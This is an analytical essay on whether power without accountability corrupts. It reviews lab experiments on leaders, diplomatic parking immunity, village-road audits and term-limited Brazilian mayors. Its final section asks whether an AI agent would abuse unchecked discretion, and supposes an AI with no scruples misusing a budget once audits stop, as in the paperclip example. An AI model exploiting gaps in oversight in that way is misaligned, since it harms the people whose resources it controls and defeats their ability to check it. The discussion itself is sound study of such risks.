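The leaders in the Swiss pay experiments decided anonymously and never had to explain themselves, so their choices don't show what might restrain them. In *Leader power and self-serving behavior*, Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2012) asked whether leaders take less when they expect to justify their decisions. Across three studies, powerful leaders who were accountable acted less self-servingly than those who were not, and accountability had less effect on leaders with little power. Rus's 2009 doctoral thesis, *The Dark Side of Leadership*, describes an experiment and a survey with the same pattern.

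### An interview about the points

The 82 Dutch business students in the experiment each believed they were leading three subordinates over a computer network, but software simulated the team. A bogus test of cognitive style had supposedly qualified them to lead. Some leaders could use their evaluations to fire or reprimand subordinates, while others could only give feedback. The team could earn 420 points by ranking twelve items found after a plane crash in the desert. The leader shared out the items, wrote emails to motivate the subordinates, and divided the points. Each point leaders kept gave them one entry in a lottery for several €50 prizes.

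Just before dividing the points, half of the leaders read that the experimenter would interview them afterwards about their reasons. The instructions stressed that the experimenter wanted to know how they had reached their decision and was not interested in the amounts. The other leaders read no such message. The table shows the average number of points the leaders kept. An equal share was 105 points.

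| Leader's power over subordinates | Expected an interview | Did not expect one |
|---|---|---|
| Could fire or reprimand | 121.00 | 149.14 |
| Could only give feedback | 123.91 | 124.90 |

Among leaders who could fire people, those expecting an interview kept 28 fewer points than those not expecting one (p = .001), a difference of about one standard deviation. Among the other leaders, the difference was one point. The two effects differed significantly (p = .02). Each group had only about 20 leaders, so the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 12 to 44 points for the powerful leaders.

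Even with the interview, the powerful leaders kept 15% more than an equal share, close to the 14% extra that De Cremer and van Dijk's randomly appointed leaders had taken from their fund. People seem to accept leaders taking roughly this much extra, and a student preparing for an interview could easily defend it, but would find it harder to defend keeping 149 points. Accountability may therefore have stopped the leaders only from taking more than they could justify, without weakening their belief that they deserved more than their subordinates.

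The results also count against the idea that unchecked discretion is enough to corrupt. Every leader could divide the points however they liked, so the leaders who could fire people had more power but no more discretion over the money. If discretion were enough, the weaker leaders should also have taken more when nobody was going to question them, and they didn't. However, the leaders divided the points before the team had finished its ranking, so some who couldn't threaten their subordinates may have paid them well to keep them working. If so, expecting an interview would have made little difference to how much those leaders took.

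A different problem is that the instructions about the interview also included a reminder to keep in mind why they were dividing the points as they did, which leaders in the comparison group didn't get. Thinking about their reasons might have been enough to make leaders fairer, even if they didn't expect anyone to ask about those reasons.

Rus surveyed 166 British managers with at least three subordinates. They rated how powerful they felt at work, how accountable they felt, and how often in the past year they had done eight self-serving things, such as shifting the blame for their own mistake onto a subordinate. Among managers who felt powerful (one standard deviation above average), those who felt more accountable reported less self-serving behaviour, with a standardised coefficient of −.28 (p = .002). Among managers who felt less powerful, the coefficient was −.03.

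In this sample, managers who felt more powerful also tended to feel more accountable (r = .44), whereas the experiment had separated the two. That may help to explain why managers who felt powerful were no more self-serving overall. The published coefficients imply that among managers who felt unusually accountable, the more powerful ones were slightly less self-serving. But getting away with taking credit for other people's work may make a manager feel unaccountable, so the survey can't show whether the feeling or the behavior came first. The survey also relies on managers to admit blaming their subordinates.

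### Punishment, second thoughts and reputation

Suppose head office tells our manager that it will ask her to explain her expense claims. She may fear a penalty. If padding a claim gains her an amount g, the chance of being caught is q and the penalty is s, padding pays when:

g > q·s

If someone who pads a claim by £50 has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalty must be more than £500 to make padding unprofitable. This kind of deterrence works even on people without scruples.

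She may also think more carefully. As she imagines the questions she will face, she may notice that she has no good answer to some of them and drop the claim before submitting it. This can happen only if she knows before deciding that she will be questioned, but no threat is needed.

Or she may not want head office to think badly of her. Concern for her reputation could restrain her even if she faced no penalty and didn't rethink what is right or wrong. The effect of this concern depends on who will find out and what they disapprove of.

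Fear of a formal penalty can't easily explain the behaviour of Rus's leaders, because their instructions didn't mention one. The interviewer's disapproval was the worst they had reason to expect. Rus emphasises careful thinking, arguing that accountable leaders weigh the alternatives and look for the most defensible one. In the 2010 studies, more powerful leaders had relied more on their own beliefs about leadership, and expecting an interview might make them consider other people's beliefs. But the experiment did not separate careful thinking from embarrassment. To confirm that the instructions had worked, Rus used a single score that combined statements about concentrating on the process with statements about expecting to explain it.

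An experimenter could separate the effects of careful thinking and reputation by comparing three groups of leaders. The first would write down their reasons and then destroy what they wrote. The second would know that the experimenter would see how many points they had kept but would not ask why. The third would face neither condition. The first group should take less than the third if careful thinking restrains leaders, and the second group should take less than the third if concern for reputation does.

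### When accountability improves judgement

Much of the theory behind these experiments comes from a 1999 review by the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock says that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement and choice. People become more self-critical and less prone to bias only when they expect questions from an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and feel no pressure to justify something they have already said or done.

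These conditions rule out easier ways of coping. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) sets out a model in which people who know their audience's view, and have not yet committed themselves, move towards it. People who have already taken a position put their effort into defending it. People have a strong reason to anticipate objections from several sides only when neither option is available.

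Conformity to a known audience may be enough to restrain a self-serving leader. If our manager knows that the finance director hates large hotel bills, she will book a cheap room without much reflection. But if she answers to an executive who regards expensive hotels as a mark of rank, the prospect of explaining herself may lead her to spend more. *Do the Right Thing* found such conformity in an experiment with staff from several advertising agencies. In a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability could encourage managers to emphasise information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

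Conformity can also be superficial. In discussing how to hold intelligence analysts accountable, the National Academies distinguish changing what analysts say they think from changing how they think. Similarly, a leader may learn to give fair-sounding reasons while dividing the money the same way.

Rus's experiment was a favourable test of accountability because it met most of Tetlock's conditions. The leaders learned about the interview before dividing the points, and nobody told them what the interviewer considered fair, although they could probably guess that a researcher would not approve of greed.

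Although audits usually come after a decision, they can still influence it if people expect them. A manager who knows that head office reads expense claims every quarter can consider what it might ask before she submits one. If she first hears of an audit after padding a claim, she has every reason to defend what she did. In Rustichini and Villeval's experiment, dictators who gave little then lowered their idea of a fair gift, even though they did not have to answer to anyone. They might have lowered it further if they had had to justify themselves in public.

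### Answering for the procedure or for the result

The interviewer in Rus's experiment cared about how leaders had decided. Psychologists call answering for how one made a decision "process accountability" and answering for its results "outcome accountability". The difference matters particularly when leaders take risks with other people's money, because a selfish gamble can turn out well.

Suppose a fund manager is investing £100,000 for a client. A safe investment will gain £3,000, while a risky one has an equal chance of gaining or losing £20,000. The manager receives 10% of any gain and bears none of the losses.

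| Investment | Fund manager's expected commission | Client's expected gain after commission |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | £300 | £2,700 |
| Risky | £1,000 | −£1,000 |

The risky investment is better for the fund manager and worse for the client. Suppose the client holds the manager accountable for the result by imposing a fine of £F after a loss. The manager's expected income from the gamble falls to £(1,000 − F/2), which is still more than the £300 from the safe investment if the fine is below £1,400. Half of the managers who gamble will also win, so their clients will have no complaint. If the manager has to explain the choice instead, the gamble is hard to defend whether or not it pays off.

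Pitesa and Thau (2013) tested this contrast in three studies of financial decisions with other people's money, using different tasks, samples and ways of creating power. Power made participants more likely to choose what benefited themselves at the investors' risk, but only when they were not suitably accountable. Holding participants accountable for how they made their decisions reduced self-serving choices and weakened the effect of power. This fits Rus's finding and extends it to a setting where harm to others is possible but not certain.

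However, leaders may try to choose the form of accountability that restrains them least. In *Perilous and Unaccountable* (2024), Brady, Kakkar and Sivanathan ran 13 studies with 26,880 observations and found that dominant people took more selfish risks at other people's expense. Dominant people also preferred to answer for outcomes rather than for their decision process, and Brady and colleagues argue that this focus on results explains their risk-taking. A dominant manager might therefore ask her board to judge her only by results, which sounds demanding but would leave her free to gamble. These findings support the view that character matters as well as circumstances, but they don't show that dominant people would ignore process accountability if somebody imposed it on them.

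Some direct evidence suggests that process accountability makes people think more carefully. In an experiment described by the Rotterdam School of Management, participants studied data from a pilot test and decided how much of €100,000 to invest in a project. The best answer was €52,000, because the company would begin to lose money above that amount. Participants who had to answer for how they made the decision searched the information more thoroughly and made better decisions. But the experiment tested accuracy rather than honesty, and a selfish leader could use the extra thought to prepare a better excuse.

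Process accountability also has drawbacks. Eskenazi (2015), in *The Accountable Animal*, points out that some mental processes that are useful for judgement are hard to observe in oneself, and so hard to account for. An experienced manager who senses that a supplier is unreliable may choose it anyway if it is easier to justify on paper. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter that reviews the experiments, adds that they tend to neglect what demands for accountability imply about the relationship between the two sides. A manager who has to explain every taxi receipt may conclude that her employer doesn't trust her, and leaders who feel disrespected sometimes treat their subordinates worse. An interview with a stranger about lottery points is unlikely to cause such resentment.

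### Does power make people care less about their reputation?

If accountability works mainly through reputation, it might fail with the people who most need restraining. Lammers and colleagues suggested that power makes people less sensitive to disapproval. This is plausible because subordinates can rarely punish a boss they dislike. Cai and Wu (2017) found that people primed to feel powerful were less afraid of negative evaluation than those primed to feel powerless, but their study, like the Dutch hypocrisy experiments, had no neutral group.

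Three later preregistered experiments added neutral groups. The first used a recall prime with students, and the second had British adults fill in incomplete words, some related to dominance or subordination. Neither method changed how much participants cared about their reputation, but neither changed how powerful they felt either, so these two experiments could not test whether power affects concern for reputation.

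In the third experiment, the researchers asked participants to describe the remembered event in more detail and to rate how powerful they felt at that moment. This time, participants who recalled having power felt more powerful than the neutral group (4.77 versus 4.37 on a seven-point scale), but they were no less concerned about their reputation (5.10 versus 5.00). The 95% confidence interval for the difference in concern, calculated from the group sizes and standard deviations, is −0.26 to 0.46, so recalling power probably reduced concern only slightly, if at all. Participants who recalled being powerless again felt no less powerful than the neutral group. Across all three experiments, the correlation between feeling powerful and caring about reputation was close to zero.

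However, recalling an old job for a few minutes gave participants no actual protection from other people's disapproval and did not make them harder to dismiss. The researchers suggest that concern for reputation may depend less on a person's own power than on the power others have over them. If so, a manager would care what her staff thought if they could vote her out, however powerful she felt, but might not if they could do nothing to her. The experiments also measured concern for reputation with general statements, such as whether people consider what others say about them, rather than by observing how participants behaved in front of an audience.

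The behavioural evidence is weak, but it suggests that power does not make people indifferent to an audience. In Zhu and colleagues' meta-analysis, power made people more generous when others could see their behaviour, although that result has serious weaknesses. In Rus's experiment, expecting an interview changed the behaviour of the powerful leaders but had almost no effect on the rest.

### Would accountability reduce the double standard?

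These studies of leaders measure what people take, what risks they run with other people's money, or what they admit to having done. None measures moral hypocrisy, and no experiment published up to 2026 appears to have tested whether accountability reduces it among people with power. The closest evidence comes from research on self-enhancement, the tendency to see oneself too favourably. In that research, people evaluated themselves less favourably when they expected to explain and defend their evaluations to an audience. But self-enhancement differs from moral hypocrisy, because someone can overrate her own work without holding other people to a stricter standard.

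A leader can take less and still be just as much of a hypocrite. Suppose our manager rates the acceptability of padded claims at 6 for herself and 4 for her staff, a hypocrisy gap H of 2. Head office begins to audit her, and she stops padding for fear of being caught. Both ratings may stay the same. If head office also holds her responsible for her team's spending, she may become stricter with her staff and rate their padding at 3. H would then rise to 3, though she takes less money.

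Accountability is more likely to reduce a leader's double standard if she has to explain her judgements of herself and of her staff to the same person, because she would have to say why her long hours excuse padding and theirs do not. Even then, she might only learn to hide the double standard, so a convincing experiment would also have to measure what she does when she and her staff have the same opportunity to cheat.

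The obvious test would reuse the design of Lammers and colleagues' Experiment 5, but vary accountability instead of whether power is deserved. Participants would have high or low power, expect to justify their ratings or not, and judge an offence committed by themselves or by someone else, which makes eight groups. Testing whether accountability completely removes the effect of power on H would take about 140 people per group, or 1,120 in total. That is twice as many per group as a replication without accountability would need, because comparing the effect of power with and without accountability adds the uncertainty of both estimates. Detecting a halving of the effect would take about 4,480 people in total.

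An experimenter could test the same question with real money by repeating the 2025 shared-fund study of power abuse and telling some of the leaders in advance that they would have to explain to a stranger both what they contributed and what they forced others to contribute. If accountability reduces hypocrisy in conduct, these leaders should demand amounts closer to what they contribute themselves. They could do this by giving more or by demanding less, but only giving more would increase the group's fund.

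## What happens to officials when checks are added or removed?

In laboratory experiments on accountability, leaders divide a small sum in a short session, whereas officials hold power for years. A few researchers have studied how officials behave when a government starts enforcing a rule, sends in auditors or bars them from standing for election again. Most of these studies measure rule-breaking or missing money directly instead of relying on what people say they would do.

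### Diplomats with free parking

Until late 2002, diplomats at the United Nations could park illegally in New York without paying fines. Police ticketed their cars, but diplomatic immunity meant the city could not collect. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) counted the unpaid tickets of diplomats from 149 countries. Between November 1997 and the end of 2002, these diplomats accumulated more than 150,000, worth over $18 million. The most common offence was stopping in a loading zone, which usually meant blocking somebody's driveway or business entrance.

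All the diplomats had the same immunity, but they used it very differently. Kuwait's averaged 249 unpaid tickets each per year, Egypt's 141 and Chad's 126, while those from Norway, Sweden, Canada and Japan had almost none. Diplomats from countries with a reputation for corruption tended to have more. Fisman and Miguel estimate that moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's is associated with about 80% fewer tickets. But the raw correlation is only 0.18. Kuwait had a better corruption score than most countries, and Colombia and Ecuador had poor scores but no unpaid tickets.

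Fisman and Miguel attribute the differences between countries in diplomats' parking violations to norms, the standards of conduct that officials bring from home. Wealth does not seem to be the reason, because the pattern remained after they adjusted for national income. A drive that all humans share can't explain differences between countries either. Unchecked discretion is not enough to corrupt people, or nearly all the diplomats would have parked wherever they liked.

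Some diplomats may instead have feared trouble at home, which would have made them accountable to someone even though New York could not punish them. Fisman and Miguel found little sign of this. A search of 504 European news outlets produced only 25 stories on the subject, and a former city official said that missions rarely punished even the worst offenders. Fisman and Miguel acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive, and that the tickets may reflect what a diplomat's country tolerates more than the diplomat's own values.

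The norms also seem to have weakened with time. Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed, and the proportional increase was fastest among those from less corrupt countries. Fisman and Miguel put the average increase at 8.4% a month, but their model uses the logarithm of time, so their estimate implies an increase of only about 6% each time a diplomat's stay doubles. In a different model that compared each diplomat with himself over time, the difference between countries was no longer statistically significant.

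In October 2002 the State Department allowed New York City to take the diplomatic plates off any car with three or more unpaid tickets. The average country's unpaid tickets fell by 98%, from about 196 a year to about 4. Kuwait's fell from 249 per diplomat to fewer than one. Some of this came from diplomats paying their fines rather than parking legally, but the published estimates imply that the yearly number of tickets, paid and unpaid, still fell by about 94%. No comparison group of diplomats kept their old immunity, but the fall was so large and sudden that it is hard to think of another cause.

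The city had gained a way to penalise diplomats for their offences, but it was not watching them any more closely, since police had been recording the offences all along. The diplomats' discretion had been unchecked because nobody could penalise them, even though anyone could see what they were doing.

### Auditing village roads

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) reports an experiment that varied government audits in 608 villages in Java, Indonesia. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with government money, typically around $8,800. Elected teams of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. A project normally had about a 4% chance of a government audit. Olken randomly chose some districts whose villages would be told, before building began, that auditors would certainly come.

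To find out how much money had gone missing, Olken sent engineers to dig holes in the finished roads and measure the sand, rock and gravel. Other surveyors checked local prices and wages. He then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. Some sand blows off the truck even when nobody steals any, so he also built four short test roads to estimate the normal losses.

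About 27.7% of road spending was missing in villages without the promised audit, compared with 19.2% in villages with it. This difference of 8.5 percentage points was just short of statistical significance (p = .058). When Olken included smaller works such as culverts and retaining walls, the difference was 9.1 points and significant (p = .034). In one version of the roads-only analysis, the reduction was only 4.8 points. Taking all the estimates together, Olken puts the effect at about eight points, nearly a third of what would otherwise have gone missing.

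The expectation of an audit seems to have been enough. Villages that auditors visited both during and after construction did no better than villages they visited only after Olken's engineers had finished measuring. Olken's estimates suggest that villages responded by spending more on the roads rather than by reporting lower costs, although this result was not statistically significant.

The audits also led to more paid work for officials' relatives. In villages that were not promised an audit, relatives of officials were no more likely than their neighbours to get paid work on the road. In audited villages, the gap in favour of village officials' relatives was eight percentage points larger, and for relatives of the project's head it was 14 points larger. These are big differences, since only about 30% of households had anyone working on the project for pay. The auditors inspected the accounts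 and the road but did not check whether workers were related to the people who hired them.

Olken suggests that officials replaced one form of corruption with another that was less profitable but safer. He considers an innocent explanation, that officials who expected an inspection hired people they could trust to work hard. But in that case they should also have hired more villagers with many social ties, who had a reputation to protect, and they didn't. Relatives were also more likely than similar workers to get the better-paid skilled jobs. Olken calls this evidence suggestive rather than definitive.

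Even if the jobs were favours, they probably did not cancel out the savings. Unskilled labour made up only about a fifth of road spending, and relatives who are paid fairly for work they do haven't stolen the money. But judging the audits by missing spending alone would overstate how much they reduced abuse.

### Mayors who cannot stand again

Elections are a different kind of check, and term limits remove it on a known date. Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, so they need voters' approval to stay after the first but usually have no further election to worry about during the second. They can return after a term out of office, but only 12% of those who finished a second term in 2004 won again in 2008.

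In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) compared the two groups using audits of 476 municipalities chosen by a national lottery. The audit programme began in 2003 but examined spending since 2001, so mayors had done much of that spending without knowing it would be audited. The audit reports describe some crude schemes. In Itapetinga, the administration advertised contracts for school lunches an hour before the deadline, and the only firm to bid in time belonged to the mayor's brother.

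Ferraz and Finan base their predictions on a model in which some mayors are honest and others corrupt. Voters can't tell which is which and re-elect anyone who seems to have served them well. A corrupt mayor in his first term can take an illicit gain, r, and lose the next election, or he can behave honestly and keep his job. He takes the money only if:

r > δ(μ + E)

Here μ is the gain he expects to find in a second term, E is the value he places on holding office, and δ, a number below 1, reflects how much less he cares about the future than the present. In his second term he has nothing to lose at the polls, so he takes whatever he can. The model combines character with discretion, since only a corrupt mayor steals, and he does so when it suits him.

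Auditors linked 5.5% of the money they examined to corruption under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors. Ferraz and Finan put the first-term share at 27% lower. Adjusting for the characteristics of mayors and towns raised the gap from 1.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

But mayors weren't randomly assigned to terms, and second-term mayors differ in other ways. They may govern towns where voters tolerate corruption or be cleverer politicians, and they have had four more years to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan made a separate comparison to test each possibility.

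| Comparison | Other explanation it addresses | How much lower the corrupt share was under first-term mayors |
|---|---|---|
| Towns where the sitting mayor narrowly won or narrowly lost in 2000 | Differences between towns | 2.8 to 4.7 points |
| First-term mayors who went on to win re-election | Political ability | 4.0 points |
| First-term mayors whose characteristics predicted re-election | Political ability | 3.4 points |
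| First-term mayors who had been mayor before | Experience | 3.8 points |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor or a local legislator before | Experience | 2.7 points |

The first comparison uses close races, which a handful of votes can decide, so towns that narrowly re-elected their mayor should resemble towns that narrowly replaced him. Its estimates vary with how the margin of victory is modelled, and the lowest was not statistically significant. The last estimate in the table was not significant either. The 4.0-point gap is probably too large, because some voters in 2004 already knew the audit results and could vote out corrupt first-term mayors, which left a more honest group for the comparison.

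No single comparison addresses every alternative explanation, and Ferraz and Finan did not follow the same mayors from one term into the next. But the estimates are all in the same direction. First-term mayors also worked harder for federal grants as the election approached, and in the election year they were about 14 percentage points more likely than second-term mayors to obtain one. If experience were the main difference between the two groups, second-term mayors would be unlikely to fall behind.

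Elections had no detectable effect on offences that voters were unlikely to notice or care about, such as spending health money on teachers' salaries or inviting too few bids for work that was actually done. The auditors found about 1.6 such problems per item they examined, and first-term mayors did no better than second-term ones. The margin of error rules out a reduction of more than about 9%. Some of these problems probably came from incompetence, which elections would not deter. Mayors may have restrained themselves only where it could win votes, though the study does not show that they switched to less visible forms of theft, as Indonesian officials may have done.

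In Ferraz and Finan's estimates, the prospect of re-election made more difference in towns without local media, although their conclusion states the opposite. In towns without a radio station or newspaper, the corrupt share was 9.8 percentage points lower under first-term mayors than under second-term mayors, compared with 1.4 points in towns with either. The 9.8-point figure is uncertain because fewer than a fifth of the towns had no local media. The gap was also larger in towns that weren't the seat of a court district, at 5 points compared with about 1 point in towns that were. The simplest explanation is that journalists and judges restrain second-term mayors when elections no longer do. In Ferraz and Finan's model, a corrupt first-term mayor who expects exposure anyway also has less reason to pretend to be honest.

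### Legal immunity for politicians

Many democracies give serving politicians a form of immunity, as they do diplomats, that makes it hard to arrest or prosecute them. Reddy, Schularick and Skreta (2020), in *Immunity*, measured how strongly 90 countries protect their heads of government, ministers and legislators. Stronger protection was associated with more corruption, even after they adjusted for other factors commonly used to explain it.

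The link between immunity and corruption could arise because corrupt politicians have an obvious reason to write themselves generous protections and block reform. Countries differ in many other ways that are hard to measure, and some of these could also explain the link. Reddy and colleagues also used instrumental variables, a method that looks for differences in immunity that have no other connection with corruption, but it is hard to be sure of having found any when comparing whole countries.

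Immunity also has a legitimate purpose, since a government that controls the courts can prosecute its honest opponents. In a 2013 draft, Reddy and colleagues write that immunity may protect honest politicians from false charges, but may also encourage others to steal and attract dishonest people to politics. An early analysis of 73 democracies, summarised in *Documentation of Immunity Coding* (2013), found that immunity was associated with more corruption where courts were independent, but that the relationship was ambiguous where the legal system was weak and open to political influence. If politicians there already have little to fear from the courts, immunity gives corrupt ones less added protection.

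### Does monitoring fail when nothing follows?

As with a padded expense claim, stealing pays when the gain, g, exceeds the chance of a penalty multiplied by its cost, s. That chance has two parts: the chance that anyone examines what the official did, a, and the chance that an examination leads to a penalty, d. Stealing therefore pays when:

g > a·d·s

The three terms are multiplied together, so if any of them is near zero, the others hardly matter. For the diplomats, a was high but s was zero until the city could take their plates. Olken raised a from 0.04 to 1, which made the expected penalty 25 times larger. About 19% of road spending still went missing, so d or s must have been small.

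Olken's evidence suggests that both were. The auditors reported some fault in 90% of villages, but most were breaches of procedure. Half the villages had not kept their daily ledger properly, and 28% had too little paperwork for the materials they received. Missing paperwork may be suspicious, but it does not prove theft, and Indonesian prosecutors rarely charged village officials. The auditors were competent, since villages that scored well on the auditors' administrative checks also had less money missing according to Olken's engineers.

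The main threat was therefore embarrassment. The auditors were to read their findings aloud at a village meeting, and villagers could remember them at the next election. In villages where the head was due for re-election within two years, Olken estimates that the audits brought missing spending down to about 6%. He did not randomize the election dates, and results for subgroups are often unreliable, but the estimate is consistent with audits working better when someone can act on the findings.

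Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages, his staff sent out several hundred invitations before each meeting at which the project team had to account for its spending. In others, they included an anonymous comment form with the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40%, and villagers returned an average of 140 completed forms per meeting. Yet missing spending fell by only about two or three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

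Only 3% of the village meetings led to a serious response, such as replacing a supplier, demanding money back or calling for an outside audit. The comment forms raised that figure by 1.5 percentage points, and the invitations alone did not raise it. Olken calculates that even if every serious response had ended theft in that village, average missing spending would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

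The invitations did reduce missing wages, by between 14 and 22 percentage points, but not missing materials. Olken thinks the difference came from incentives. A labourer who discovers that the team has pocketed his pay has a good reason to complain, but a thicker layer of gravel benefits everyone only a little, so each villager can leave the complaining to somebody else.

In *Monitoring Corruption*, a draft reanalysis of the same experiment, Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) view the villagers more favourably. They find that participation greatly reduced missing spending where no audit was planned, but that the effect disappeared where one was. Villagers who know that auditors are coming may see no point in quarrelling with the village head. If this is right, adding a check can weaken an existing one, and Olken's averages hid the success of participation in villages where no audit was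 planned. But each group without audits had only 105 to 114 villages, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

Two well-known sets of results from other settings were also disappointing. In the Metaketa trials, a coordinated series of field experiments in several countries, researchers gave voters information about their politicians before an election, but on average this did not change how people voted. Politicians lose nothing when voters learn about them but don't act on it. In Washington, DC, a trial that randomly assigned body cameras to police officers found no detectable effect on how often they used force or how often the public complained about them. Recording officers does not oblige a supervisor to watch the footage or discipline anyone. But officers may already have assumed that bystanders were filming them, or may have been following their usual rules on force, so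 the null result does not prove that a lack of consequences was to blame.

Brazilian voters responded to published audits. Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared towns audited before the 2004 elections with towns audited after them and found that the audits cut sitting mayors' chances of re-election by about 20%, and by more where there was a local radio station. A later study of the programme, *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption*, estimates that the audits reduced corruption by R$567,135 a year in each municipality. It suggests that elections may have contributed because voters could remove mayors whom the auditors had exposed, and because the remaining mayors may have become more careful once they thought another audit was likely.

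Monitoring seems to work when someone who learns of the abuse is willing and able to punish the official. The punishment need not be a legal one, since the Indonesian audits cut missing spending by nearly a third with hardly any prosecutions. Monitoring can also work without anyone imposing a punishment, as long as officials believe someone will.

### What officials thought of their own conduct

These studies are better evidence about corruption than most laboratory experiments, because the officials had real power and caused actual harm. They support a modified form of the discretion explanation. Officials abused their positions less when they expected to face consequences, but some behaved well without any check that researchers could identify.

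These studies are much less informative about hypocrisy, because Fisman and Miguel, Olken, and Ferraz and Finan all measured what officials did, and none of them compared how officials judged their own offences with how they judged other people's. A diplomat who parks beside a fire hydrant may excuse others who do the same or may condemn them, and his parking tickets would be the same either way. A corrupt mayor who behaves well until his last term is deceiving the voters, but that alone does not make him a hypocrite in the sense used here.

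A sense of entitlement is just as hard to detect. Diplomats may have parked illegally more often over time because they came to see it as a privilege of their rank, or because they learned that nothing would happen to them. Members of the Indonesian road teams earned about $17 a month. Some may have felt that they deserved a little more, or that a job for a cousin was a fair reward, while others may just have seen a chance to take money.

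Researchers could study a city that is about to start enforcing a rule against its own officials. They could measure H, the gap between how officials rate their own offence and how they rate a colleague's, before enforcement begins and a year later, to see whether it shrinks along with the number of offences. If the city later dropped the penalty, they could also see whether the officials went back to their old habits.

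## Would unchecked discretion corrupt an agent without evolved drives?

The diplomats, road teams and mayors who behaved worse without checks were all human, so we can't tell whether the lack of checks corrupted them or only let them act on inherited tendencies. An AI system with the same discretion would have no ancestors who competed for rank. Psychologists, economists and AI researchers disagree about how much difference that would make.

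### The evolutionary argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI, suggested in 2008 that natural selection made humans seek power with sincere good intentions and then exploit it. A man who asked to be chief so that he could have more wives and more meat for his children would win no support, and people aren't good enough liars to hide such a motive reliably. A man who honestly believed that the present rulers were corrupt and that the tribe needed him would do better. Once in charge, he would find that he enjoyed power and that his efforts seemed to deserve some reward. He would leave more children than his rivals, and they would inherit both his sincerity and his taste for power. In *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, Yudkowsky stresses that the man never plans any of this, and describes his corruption as "the echo of ancestors who did the same and thereby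 reproduced".

Yudkowsky offered no data and acknowledged one difficulty. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to stop any man from rising far above the others, so few of our ancestors may have had much power to exploit. A reader's comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Why Does Power Corrupt?*, which reopened the argument for discussion, suggests a second mechanism that needs no special drive. Rulers come up with random ideas and believe they are doing good because their yes-men say so. An evolved drive would lead rulers towards the same few abuses, such as taking many sexual partners, whereas flattery could lead to misrule of any kind.

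Yudkowsky concludes that people who think everyone would benefit if they seized power should distrust that thought, because the brain producing it is itself faulty. He recommends a flat rule against cheating to gain power, even for the good of the tribe. But he would not apply the rule to a society of AIs that estimated consequences accurately. He writes that a "Friendly AI", his term for a system built to have good aims, would no more develop a tendency to corruption by itself than its transistors would start to bleed.

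Sceptics about AI risk start from a similar premise and reach a more comforting conclusion. Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that the goal must come from somewhere else. He thinks people who fear that robots will depose their masters are projecting "alpha-male psychology" onto machines. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent, yet they live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* gives the same answer to the "gorilla problem", the computer scientist Stuart Russell's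 worry that people could end up at the mercy of cleverer machines, as gorillas are at ours.

The sceptics may well be right that intelligence alone creates no wish to dominate, but an agent can harm people without such a wish. The economist Caplan (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's example of a machine that wants only to make paperclips. It hates nobody, but it could use the atoms in people's bodies. Caplan agrees that AIs are not "automatically nice". An AI system with no urge to rule anyone could likewise misuse our manager's expense budget if the money served its goal.

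### Corruption as a formula

Robert Klitgaard, who studies corruption in developing countries, puts the blame on the situation. Klitgaard (1998), in *International Cooperation Against Corruption*, summarises his view as a formula:

C = M + D − A

Robert Klitgaard's formula is that corruption equals monopoly plus discretion minus accountability. By this formula, corruption is likely if our manager is the only person who can approve claims, decides them as she likes and never has to explain herself. Klitgaard applies it to public, private and non-profit bodies alike, and calls corruption "a crime of calculation, not passion". In *Remarks By Robert Klitgaard at the Carter Center Conference*, he says we can assess how vulnerable a system is to corruption without analysing anyone's morals or attitudes. This suggests an AI system in the manager's job would need the same checks as she does.

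Klitgaard's formula is more a slogan than an equation, since nobody can measure monopoly and accountability in the same units. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Klitgaard’s Misleading “Corruption Formula”* calls it "affirmatively misleading". An official with no discretion can't abuse it, yet the formula, taken literally, implies that enough monopoly can make up for the lack of discretion. Aidt's *Economic Analysis of Corruption* (2003) instead lists three necessary conditions. Officials must have discretion, they must be able to use it to extract an economic rent (roughly, a gain beyond what they could earn in open competition), and institutions must be weak enough to leave them an incentive to do so.

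The condition about rents matters most for an AI system, because it requires something that the agent would benefit from taking. Klitgaard's formula has no term for this and rests on the assumption that the official wants money. Elsewhere in the article, he notes that many officials earn too little to support a family, and that a few "saints" resist every temptation.

Groenendijk (1997), in *A principal-agent model of corruption*, attributes an agent's discretion to what he knows that his employer doesn't. A garage mechanic has no authority over a car's owner, but the owner can't easily tell whether the work was necessary. An AI system that made more decisions than a manager could check could therefore have a great deal of discretion, even if she signed off on all of them.

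### Permission without a motive

As before, padding a claim pays if the gain, b, exceeds the chance of detection, p, times the penalty, s. But that leaves out how much the agent minds doing wrong. If we add this moral cost, m, abuse pays when:

b > p·s + m

Suppose audits catch one padded claim in ten and the penalty is £300, so the expected penalty is £30. The company then stops the audits, so p falls to zero. The table shows what four agents would do. The amounts are in pounds for convenience, but an AI system's gains and costs would be in whatever units its goals use.

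| Agent | b | m | With audits | Without audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted manager | £50 | £30 | Honest (50 < 60) | Pads the claim (50 > 30) |
| Scrupulous manager | £50 | £80 | Honest (50 < 110) | Honest (50 < 80) |
| Agent that gains nothing | £0 | £0 | Honest (0 < 30) | Honest (0 = 0) |
| Agent with a tiny gain and no scruples | £1 | £0 | Honest (1 < 30) | Pads the claim (1 > 0) |

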